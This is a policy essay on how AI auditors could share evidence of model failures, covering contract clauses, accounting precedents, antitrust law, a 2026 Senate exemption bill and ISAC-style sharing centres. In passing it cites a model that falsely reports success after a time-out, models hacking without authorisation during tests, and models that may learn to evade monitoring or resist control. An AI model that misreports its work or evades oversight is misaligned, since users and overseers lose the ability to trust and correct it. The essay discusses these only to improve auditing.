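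An accountant who has seen a project fail at one client may warn another client that is considering something similar, as long as the warning doesn't reveal confidential details. If the information is sensitive and the new client could work out where it came from, the accountant should first get the old client's permission. Under a rule like this, Auditor A could advise every client to check what its agent says after a time-out. OpenAI's excerpts seem to give testers less freedom than this.

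Accountants also talk to one another when a company changes auditors. Under US standards for public companies, the incoming auditor must ask the outgoing one about management's honesty, disagreements over accounting, any fraud or illegal acts that the auditor reported to the audit committee, and why the company is switching. The client must first give permission. If it refuses, the incoming auditor must ask why and consider the answer when deciding whether to accept the job. AI auditors could adopt this practice immediately. It would keep a developer from escaping an awkward finding by changing auditors, but it wouldn't reveal anomalies that recur across developers, because both auditors would be discussing the same client.

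Many US firms that audit private companies must undergo peer review every three years, in which another firm inspects a sample of their work across clients. The AICPA's code lets the reviewer read confidential files without asking each client, but the reviewer must not disclose or exploit what it learns. Its task is to judge the auditor's work, not to look for problems that several clients share.

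The closest match to a pool is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. It inspects selected audits at many firms and publishes reports that name the audit firm but call its clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on. The PCAOB may also publish general reports on problems found at several firms, but these can't identify the firms when discussing weaknesses in quality controls that aren't already public. Its staff reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, up from 40% in 2022, and described the most common kinds. Inspectors can calculate this rate because they know how many audits they examined, which isn't possible with a pool of voluntary reports. It isn't the rate for all audits, though, because inspectors choose many that look risky.

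Confidential information has leaked even from this system. Former PCAOB staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over its use of the lists and over cheating on training exams. An AI hub would face a similar risk, because auditors, developers and the hub would all want to hire from the same small group of experts.

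AI auditors can likewise ask for consent and report a refusal, keep general lessons while protecting details, and publish common problems without naming clients. But an AI hub would depend on voluntary contributions unless a government gave it powers like the PCAOB's. Congress gave the PCAOB access to auditors' files and protected the material that firms prepare for its inspections from use in civil lawsuits. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI because "Developer A" might be one of five companies, while "Issuer A" could be any of thousands of public companies.

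### A clause that would permit sharing

Since a 2023 revision, the international ethics code for accountants has suggested what they should tell a client when asking to use its confidential information for purposes such as research or benchmarking. They should explain what information they want to use, why, who will use it, and whether the output could identify the client. A clause in an AI audit contract could settle the same questions in advance. The following draft is hypothetical, and its time limits are only examples.

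> The Auditor may report to the Hub any Anomaly that it finds during the audit, and any that it tested for and did not find. A report may contain the type of Anomaly, a description, the number of trials and failures, the test and grader, and a script that reproduces the Anomaly with invented data. It may not contain the Client's name, logs, personal data, hidden instructions, model weights, training methods or release plans. The Auditor will give the Hub the model's name and version separately. The Hub may use them to match reports but may not pass them on without the Client's written consent. The Hub may show reports only to auditors who have signed its confidentiality rules, and those auditors may use the reports only to find, explain and fix Anomalies. The Auditor will show the Client each report ten business days before sending it. The Client may remove anything that a report may not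 contain, and may delay the script for up to 45 days while it fixes the Anomaly. It may not block a report because the finding is unfavorable.

Paragraph 1 lets the auditor share negative results too, because a pool needs them to calculate rates. A client might welcome this, since negative results show that its model did well. But it might also worry that a list of tests would reveal what it hired the auditor to investigate.

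Paragraph 2 lets auditors share most of what others need to recognize and reproduce a failure, but not the logs or the training methods. Clients have the least reason to object to sharing the type and the numbers. They will probably resist sharing the description and script most, because either could help an attacker or a rival. Excluding training methods makes the clause easier to accept, but auditors may then have to work out causes for themselves. A client that wanted help with a difficult fault could agree to share more.

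Paragraph 3 lets the hub distinguish a fault in one product from an industry-wide pattern, but it also makes the hub an attractive target for attackers. A client that doesn't trust the hub's security might refuse paragraph 3 but accept the rest of the clause.

Paragraph 4 protects the client legally as well as commercially. Information can lose its trade secret status if the owner shares it with people who have no duty to keep it secret, so every recipient needs to be under such a duty. The client may also object to particular recipients. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire,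 but a developer might still want to exclude any auditor in which a competitor holds shares. The hub could offer that option.

Before the script is shared, the client gets notice and time to remove secrets and fix the problem, much as OpenAI wants before its assessors publish. The delay applies only to the script, so the hub would still learn within ten business days that someone had seen this type of anomaly. Even ten days might be too slow for a failure that was already hurting people, so the parties could agree on a shorter period for emergencies. The ban on blocking unfavorable findings follows SecureBio's practice and Apollo's terms with OpenAI, so some developers have already accepted something like it for public reports.

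A client's lawyers may object more broadly because each report is a dated record that the client knew about a fault, and someone who later sued the client could try to get it from the hub. The auditor's own report is already such a record, but the clause would put a second copy outside the client's control. Whether the law should shield these copies is partly a question of immunity from suit.

In return, the client would learn about failures that other companies had found, perhaps before its own customers ran into them. That benefit is greatest for companies like the hospital group and the insurer, which use models they did not build and can't inspect. A leading developer with a large testing staff would learn less from others and has more to lose. It might still agree if customers or insurers began to expect it to, or if all its competitors had signed.

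The clause can release only the client's own information. The hospital group may have promised the model's developer to keep certain technical details private, and it can't cancel that promise by signing a contract with its auditor. Auditor B would need the developer's permission too, or have to leave those details out.

Bargaining power may matter more than the clause's wording. An auditor that insists on the clause could lose the job to one that doesn't, and auditors need access more than most developers need any particular auditor. Auditors would have more bargaining power if they all refused to work without the clause, but such an agreement between competitors could raise antitrust problems.

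## When does antitrust law allow competitors to share?

Antitrust law lets competitors exchange many kinds of information, and a description of how a model failed is among the safer kinds. The danger comes from other information that might be shared with it, such as an auditor's fees or a developer's release date, and from what the companies agree to do afterwards. No court appears to have applied these rules to AI auditors, so any answer is a prediction based on cases about other industries.

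### How US courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them whatever their motives or effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendant can answer that the agreement also improves competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

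Exchanges of information normally fall under the rule of reason, unless they are part of something like a price-fixing deal. But competitors can break the law through an exchange alone. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern US told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge the same price, but the Supreme Court still ruled against them because a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were nearly identical and customers chose mainly on price. A seller who knew a rival's quote had little reason to go far below it. In 1978, the Court made clear that such exchanges are not automatically illegal and that judges should consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information.

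*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) gives a fuller list of factors. An employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down salaries by sharing detailed pay data, and a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. The court considered whether a few companies dominated the market, whether the data were current or old, whether they were specific or aggregated, and whether the public could see them. Regular meetings to discuss the data also counted against the companies. The suit went ahead even though a consulting firm had compiled the figures, so routing evidence through a hub would not automatically make an exchange between auditors lawful.

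If an exchange did restrain competition, the main obstacle to defending it on safety grounds would be *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code banned members from competing on price for a job, which the society defended by arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that a restraint makes competition work better, but not that competition is itself harmful.

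This matters less for a pool of evidence than it may seem. If an exchange doesn't restrain competition, the auditors don't need a defense. If a plaintiff could show some harm to competition, the auditors could answer that shared evidence improves their audits and helps developers sell better products, and courts accept benefits of that kind. Their defense would be much weaker if they argued that the market was moving too fast.

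### The European approach

EU law reaches similar results in a slightly different way. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition, either "by object", meaning by their nature, or by their effects. The information exchange chapter of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describes exchanges that the Commission generally treats as restrictions by object. These include exchanges about current or future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

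The last of these could apply to an AI auditor's report without the auditor intending it. A report that a developer's next model can't reliably use tools describes a future product, and customers would care about it. Sharing the same report about a model already on sale is much safer.

For exchanges that are not restrictions by object, the guidelines use much the same factors as *Todd*. Exchanges are riskier in concentrated markets, and less risky if the data are old, public or aggregated so that nobody can identify a company. A single exchange can be enough to break the law. If a company receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market, EU law presumes that the company used the information, unless the company publicly distanced itself from the exchange or reported it to the authorities. Companies can defend a restrictive exchange by showing that it creates benefits, that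 consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains.

The guidelines recommend using an independent third party to collect and filter sensitive data, but the third party can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that sold no plastic additives itself but had organized meetings and collected sales data for cartels of companies that made them. A hub that passed one developer's launch plans to another could also be fined.

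### Auditors compete, and so do their clients

An exchange between AI auditors affects both the auditors, who compete for work, and their clients, who may compete for customers. In the earlier time-out example, the hospital group and the insurer are not rivals, so the main concern is competition between their auditors. If the auditors work for two leading developers, an exchange could also help those developers coordinate. Both markets are concentrated, which counts against auditors under *Container* and *Todd*, but the nature of the information usually counts in their favor.

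| What auditors share or agree on | Which competition it could harm | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Combined counts of anomalies | Little, if nobody can tell which client a count concerns | Low |
| Test methods | Auditors' competition to build better tests | Low if each auditor can still use other methods |
| Fees and bids | Auditors' competition on price | High; agreeing on fees is illegal per se |
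| Clients' plans | Developers' competition over launches, features and prices | High |
| A joint refusal to certify a model | The developer's ability to reach customers | High, and in some cases illegal per se |

Counts are safe mainly because they reveal so little. US agencies once published a "safety zone" for sharing health care data. They would normally not challenge a survey of prices or pay if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, so it no longer protects anyone, but it still shows roughly what they considered harmless. Neither the three auditors in the example nor the four assessors at OpenAI would have met the five-provider minimum.

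The three-month delay would be a bigger problem. Antitrust law favors old data because old prices are less useful for coordination, but an auditor wants to warn others while the model is still in use. Auditors probably don't need to wait before sharing a technical fault in a released model, since the fault reveals little about anyone's future prices or plans. Unreleased models require more care. Suppose a developer learns that a rival's next model keeps deleting users' files. It might guess that the rival will launch late and then delay its own model or charge more for it, an effect similar to that of sharing the launch date.

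Sharing a test rarely harms competition and may increase it, because a small auditor can then do work that only a large one could before. Sharing becomes riskier if auditors agree to use only the shared tests. A developer could no longer hire an auditor with a better method, and auditors would have less reason to invent one. Treating the shared tests as a minimum that any auditor can exceed avoids most of this harm.

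The pool should not include the fees auditors charge. Being a nonprofit is no defense, as the engineers' society case showed. The pool should also exclude clients' plans, including release dates, prices, computing budgets and features that the developer has not announced.

A joint refusal to certify is different from sharing evidence because the auditors would be agreeing on what to do with the evidence. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval, and that utilities in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the company sue on the theory that this was an illegal boycott. Certification programs can be lawful when their tests are objective and competitors don't control the outcome. But auditors who agreed not to certify a particular model would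 risk a lawsuit. If each auditor read the same evidence and separately decided not to certify, there would be no agreement to challenge.

The same distinction applies if auditors refuse to work without a contract clause that permits sharing. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to make poor decisions about patients' care. The Supreme Court ruled against the dentists under the rule of reason. Auditors would be trying to release information rather than withhold it, but a client could still complain that they had taken away its choice of terms. It would be much safer to publish a model clause and leave each auditor free to use, change or ignore it.

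### What the US agencies have said

The most encouraging precedent is from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the agencies had found that some companies hesitated to share because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies assured companies that antitrust law was not an obstacle to legitimate sharing, because information about threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

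Much of this reasoning would apply to a script that makes a model misreport a time-out, but the statement covers only cybersecurity, and the agencies have issued no equivalent for AI. In December 2024 the DOJ and FTC withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research groups urged the agencies to cover AI security in it.

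The withdrawal didn't change the law, because guidelines only describe how agencies intend to enforce it. But lawyers lost a document they could cite when telling a client that a plan looked safe.

A group with a specific plan can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In October 2014, the DOJ told CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform for companies to share reports of cyberattacks. A hub for AI auditors could make a similar request.

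Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, too long for researchers with an urgent finding. This is a good objection to requesting a letter for each incident, but a weaker one to a standing pool, which would need only one letter before it opened, provided it kept to the plan it had described. A favorable letter would still not bind state enforcers or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

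The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against those damages. Members of a qualifying joint venture who notify the government face the rule of reason, and normally only single damages, for the conduct they disclosed. The act covers exchanging and analyzing research information, but generally not prices or costs. Just Security regards the act as mostly unsuitable for AI security because it assumes a formal contract, while developers' researchers need to be able to call one another. Auditors in a pool would need a contract anyway, so the act might suit them better, though they would have to accept a public notice that named them.

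Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would settle some of these doubts by statute. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, numbered S. 5105, would create an antitrust exemption for work on six "covered" risks. They are the potential for AI to:

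- be stolen, copied, weaponized or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, test, control or shut it down
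- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would protect organizations that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if the organizations first sent the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

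Both kinds of conduct would have to be for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with covered risks, though the bill allows other purposes to account for "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action. Those exchanging information would also have to act in good faith. Anyone who receives it would have to use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. A defendant relying on the exemption would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information would remain illegal.

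Auditors would qualify for the exemption, which applies to any "non-Federal entity". The bill takes this term from CISA 2015, the US law on sharing cyber threat information. It includes both companies and nonprofits but excludes foreign governments, so the UK AI Security Institute would not be covered. The fourth risk also mentions evaluators and auditors by name, among those whose ability to oversee an AI system matters.

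Many anomalies would not qualify. A hiring model that favors men, or a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice, involves none of the six risks. Unauthorized hacking by models during tests clearly involves one of them. The time-out failure is harder to place. A model that falsely reports success is harder for its user to oversee, and the fourth risk explicitly includes deceptive activity. But a court might decide that a missed appointment doesn't "substantially" reduce anyone's control.

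An auditor may not know at first whether an anomaly concerns one of the bill's six risks. A small oddity might turn out to be an early sign that models are learning to evade monitoring, and finding that out is one reason to have a pool. The bill helps somewhat because its covered purposes include identifying and investigating risks as well as fixing them. But an auditor who sent every anomaly to the pool would have trouble proving that all but an insubstantial part of the exchange concerned the six risks. A separate channel for serious anomalies would be easier to defend. Ordinary failures would go through another channel without the exemption, where sharing them would probably be lawful anyway.

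The internal controls would also affect auditors' business. Auditor B would be protected if it used a test from the pool to look for loss of control, but it might lose the exemption for that exchange if it turned the test into a general product and sold it to banks.

The bill provides only that covered conduct does not violate antitrust law. An auditor would still owe its client any duties under a contract or trade-secret law, and those duties are probably a bigger obstacle to sharing than antitrust law.

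### Does legal fear stop companies from sharing?

Several accounts suggest that antitrust concerns discourage AI developers from collaborating. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the Forum's members had to be conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all, even though the Forum has an arrangement for sharing some safety information. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that company lawyers are a central reason for not collaborating more. It also cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious legal teams would rarely let ordinary employees of rival companies cooperate without guidance or a safe harbor.

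People in the industry report that antitrust law holds them back, but much of this evidence comes from those who would benefit from an exemption. The article was written by people who had developed a proposal for legislation like this and advised the sponsors. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. A company that doesn't want to help its competitors may use antitrust law as an excuse, and the testimony can't show how often that happens.

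The bill also contains little about auditors. In *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Senator Adam Schiff's office presents it mainly as a response to distillation by Chinese companies, citing Anthropic's discovery of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Developers need to compare account details and suspicious prompts to stop such campaigns, whereas auditors need to compare failures, which their contracts would often forbid even if antitrust law were clear.

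The history of cybersecurity gives supporters a better argument. Enough doubt remained after the 2014 statement that Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Just Security concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but says it made the law clearer. A statute can also protect companies from private suits, which agency statements can't do.

### Sharing evidence and slowing down

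In September 2026, the debate shifted mainly to whether AI companies could agree to slow down. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. He wanted the US government to help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, though Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

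Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent subscribers across the country.

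The plaintiffs will have to show that the four executives made an agreement and didn't just like the same idea. If they did, the companies could have trouble defending it. An agreement to improve a product more slowly looks like an agreement to produce less of it, and *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to defend such an agreement by arguing that slower is safer. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption. As Huamani describes it, the complaint targets collective restraint, not the exchange of evidence about how models fail.

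A plaintiff might still claim that developers had used the pool to coordinate if, for example, three of them learned of the same anomaly through their auditors and all postponed their launches that week. Each developer could have had its own good reason to postpone. A hub could make that easier to prove by sending its reports without recommendations about launches, keeping developers' commercial staff out of its meetings, and recording what people discussed.

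Most published objections to an exemption also concern slowing down. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing ones work together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in *Washington Monthly*, calls the request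 a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

The administration is not against all coordination, however. In April 2026 it promised to help companies work together against distillation.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts, quoted anonymously, how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and noted that agency guidance is easier to amend or withdraw. Several mentioned business review letters, and one asked that they be issued promptly.

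These objections are much weaker against a pool of anomalies, which wouldn't restrict anyone's output and could be open to new auditors and small developers. Ferguson's worry about entrenched companies would apply if the largest developers controlled the hub and decided who could join. The Schiff-Banks bill is open to the broader criticism because it would protect agreements to delay AI as well as exchanges of information. A bill that protected only the exchanges would attract less opposition, but it would also offer less to developers who want to coordinate their releases.

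Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court established in 1943, federal antitrust law doesn't apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises. For auditors, a state official would have to review how the pool worked, which seems like a lot of oversight for exchanges that are probably lawful already.

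### What happened to the bill

Supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Democrats then stopped the bill from advancing in July because they opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

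In early November, banks and utilities were still asking Congress to use the defense bill for a long extension of CISA 2015, whose protections were due to lapse on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It is unclear whether any version of the defense bill still contained the AI exemption by then. The Schiff-Banks bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so auditors who want to open a pool soon should plan to work under existing antitrust law.

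## Would a membership sharing center work for auditors?

Auditors could use a membership center to share descriptions of failures and tests that reproduce them, which is the evidence they most need to compare. Companies have run such centers for security information since the 1990s. But a bank that reports a cyberattack is sharing its own information about a criminal who threatens every bank, while an auditor would be sharing a client's information about a flaw in the client's own product. No existing or planned AI center appears to offer membership to auditors.

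### From one report to an alert

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization through which companies in one sector share security information. The US government called for such centers in 1998, and financial companies opened one of the first, FS-ISAC, the next year. Larger members typically pay higher fees. To keep alerts from attackers, a center checks that applicants belong to the sector and has them sign confidentiality rules.

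Suppose a bank receives an email with malware disguised as an invoice. Its security team enters the sender's address and the malware's digital fingerprint on the center's website, under the bank's name or anonymously. An analyst at the center removes anything else that identifies the bank, checks that blocking the address wouldn't cut off a legitimate service, and searches earlier reports. Two other banks reported the same fingerprint that week, so the analyst combines the three reports into one alert and adds advice. Members load the fingerprint into their filters and tell the center if they find a match.

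The alert also carries a Traffic Light Protocol label, which sets how widely recipients may share the alert. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol. The last column of the table lists possible ways for auditors to use each label.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use by auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | An unfixed fault in an unreleased model |
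| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | A script that reproduces a failure |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know | Advice on protecting a product from a known fault |
| Green | The wider community, but not through public channels | A description of a fault that the developer has fixed |
| Clear | Anyone | Yearly counts |

The difference between the two amber labels matters more to auditors than to banks. If Auditor A labeled its time-out script Amber, Auditor B could pass it to its own client, which might compete with Auditor A's client. Amber+Strict would be a safer default. The labels are only a convention, so the center's membership contract would have to make them binding.

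An auditors' center would also need different analysts. A computer can match two malware fingerprints exactly, but two descriptions of the same model failure may share few words. A skilled analyst would have to run the scripts on several models and judge whether the failures were the same. However, the center would handle far fewer reports than a bank's center does.

### What happened to the government's program

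There is little public evidence of how many attacks ISACs prevent, and their leaders mostly offer anecdotes. At a 2026 conference, Health-ISAC head Denise Anderson recalled that hackers linked to Iran attacked US banks in 2012 and hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared its name with a large one. FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports.

Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free, voluntary program that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2016. Companies, government agencies and ISACs use it to exchange technical signs of attacks, called indicators, directly between their computers. The figures below come from DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). (The CISA in the title is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security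 Agency, which runs the program, not the 2015 law.)

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single contributors account for most of the swings in the last column. Sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private security platform, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

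The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on weak efforts to recruit and keep them. Officials also said that recipients had trouble finding the indicators relevant to their sector and that some preferred smaller, more tailored collections. The ten participants who gave the inspector general feedback found the program useful, but 125 others didn't respond, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

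So a channel can be free, automatic and anonymous and still lose two thirds of its users. An AI pool could also depend on one contributor. METR has worked with more of the leading developers than most auditors, so the pool might seem to be working well until METR's terms with those developers changed.

ISAC leaders say that members share when they get something useful back and trust the people they share with. In FS-ISAC's early days, Anderson said, banks didn't want to put their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. The center made sharing easier, and when members "actually saw who was sharing, they shared more." Pam Lindemoen of the retail industry's ISAC warned that poor-quality automated alerts could destroy that trust. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its security chief, Errol Weiss,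 stresses legal exposure, which he says keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

In Anderson's experience, naming contributors encourages sharing, but an auditor's name may be enough to identify its client. A center could instead send members a quarterly list of the auditors that had contributed, without linking them to particular reports.

### Why auditors might hold back

Economists began to study these incentives soon after the first ISACs opened. In a 2003 model, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that companies can reach the same level of security at lower cost by sharing security information. But each company would rather use what the others have learned and contribute nothing, so without a reward for contributing, sharing breaks down and companies spend too little on security.

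In a small example, auditors A and B each have one finding. Each auditor gains 3 by receiving the other's finding, because its audits improve. It loses 2 by sharing its own, because sharing takes staff time and gives up an advantage over its rival.

| | B shares | B doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| A doesn't share | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

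Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by not sharing. The same is true for B, so neither shares and both get 0, even though each would get 1 if both shared.

A center can change this by letting only contributors read reports. If B shares and A doesn't, A now gets 0 instead of 3, so A does better by sharing as long as it expects B to share. A still loses 2 if it shares alone. The center could reduce that risk by holding each finding until the other arrives, so a lone contributor would waste only the time it spent writing the report. But urgent warnings shouldn't wait for an exchange. Auditors might also submit trivial findings just to keep their access. The center could partly address this by counting negative results as contributions. The pool needs them anyway, and they reveal less than a new test does.

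Fear of losing a client is a harder problem. Suppose sharing also brings a 5% chance of losing a client worth 40. That adds 2 to the expected cost, for a total of 4. Each auditor then ends up with −1 even if both share, so neither would want to join and no rule about access can help. The center would have to make the loss less likely, either by hiding the client's identity better or by having the client agree to sharing in its contract. It could also pay auditors for their reports. If the public gains more than the 2 that the auditors lose between them, the center is still worth having, which is an argument for outside funding.

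Findings also have commercial value, because an auditor with a test nobody else has can offer clients something its rivals can't. A nonprofit may want credit for a discovery even if it has nothing to sell. A center could keep the author's name on a test, if the client agreed, and give the author the first chance to publish it.

In 2005, Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more hopeful than Gordon and colleagues. In their model, sharing and investment in security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries. This result depends partly on customers wanting to buy from companies with better security. But an auditor's customer is the company it examines, which may not want a tougher audit. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that developers could shop around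 for the least demanding evaluator, so strict ones would lose business. If they are right, Gordon and colleagues' model fits auditors better, and a center shouldn't expect auditors to share just because it would improve their work.

### The candidates

The US government has planned an ISAC for AI since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said a draft memo was still going through government and there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that the government wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. The center does not appear to have opened since.

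Other federal channels exist, but they are for security problems. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. A group announced in July 2026 brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

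A presidential task force went somewhat further in November by discussing national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that it announced no new requirement. The cybersecurity agency has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

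Some people in the industry would rather use existing organizations than create a new one. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that ISACs already discuss it, and that a new body would repeat their work. The Frontier Model Forum's director makes a similar case in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) and adds that channels should favor useful signals over volume. This is a good argument about attacks, but it has little bearing on the time-out failure, because there is no attacker for an ISAC to track.

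The Forum's own channel comes closer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Vulnerabilities" include flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality". That could cover the time-out failure, but the examples are all ways of attacking or manipulating a model.

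By February 2026 the companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), among other things. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies." The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends drawing on expertise from related fields, particularly cybersecurity. Auditors might be allowed to join later, but they would then be reporting failures in a forum that their largest clients fund.

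The most detailed design is in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. They ranked information sharing second in importance among the priorities they considered. The agenda proposes an AI-focused ISAC or something similar, and its scope would include near misses and "AI-specific failure modes" as well as attacks. It recommends that such a body:

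- define what members may share, and keep safety work separate from commercial coordination
- control who can see sensitive reports and restrict what they may do with them
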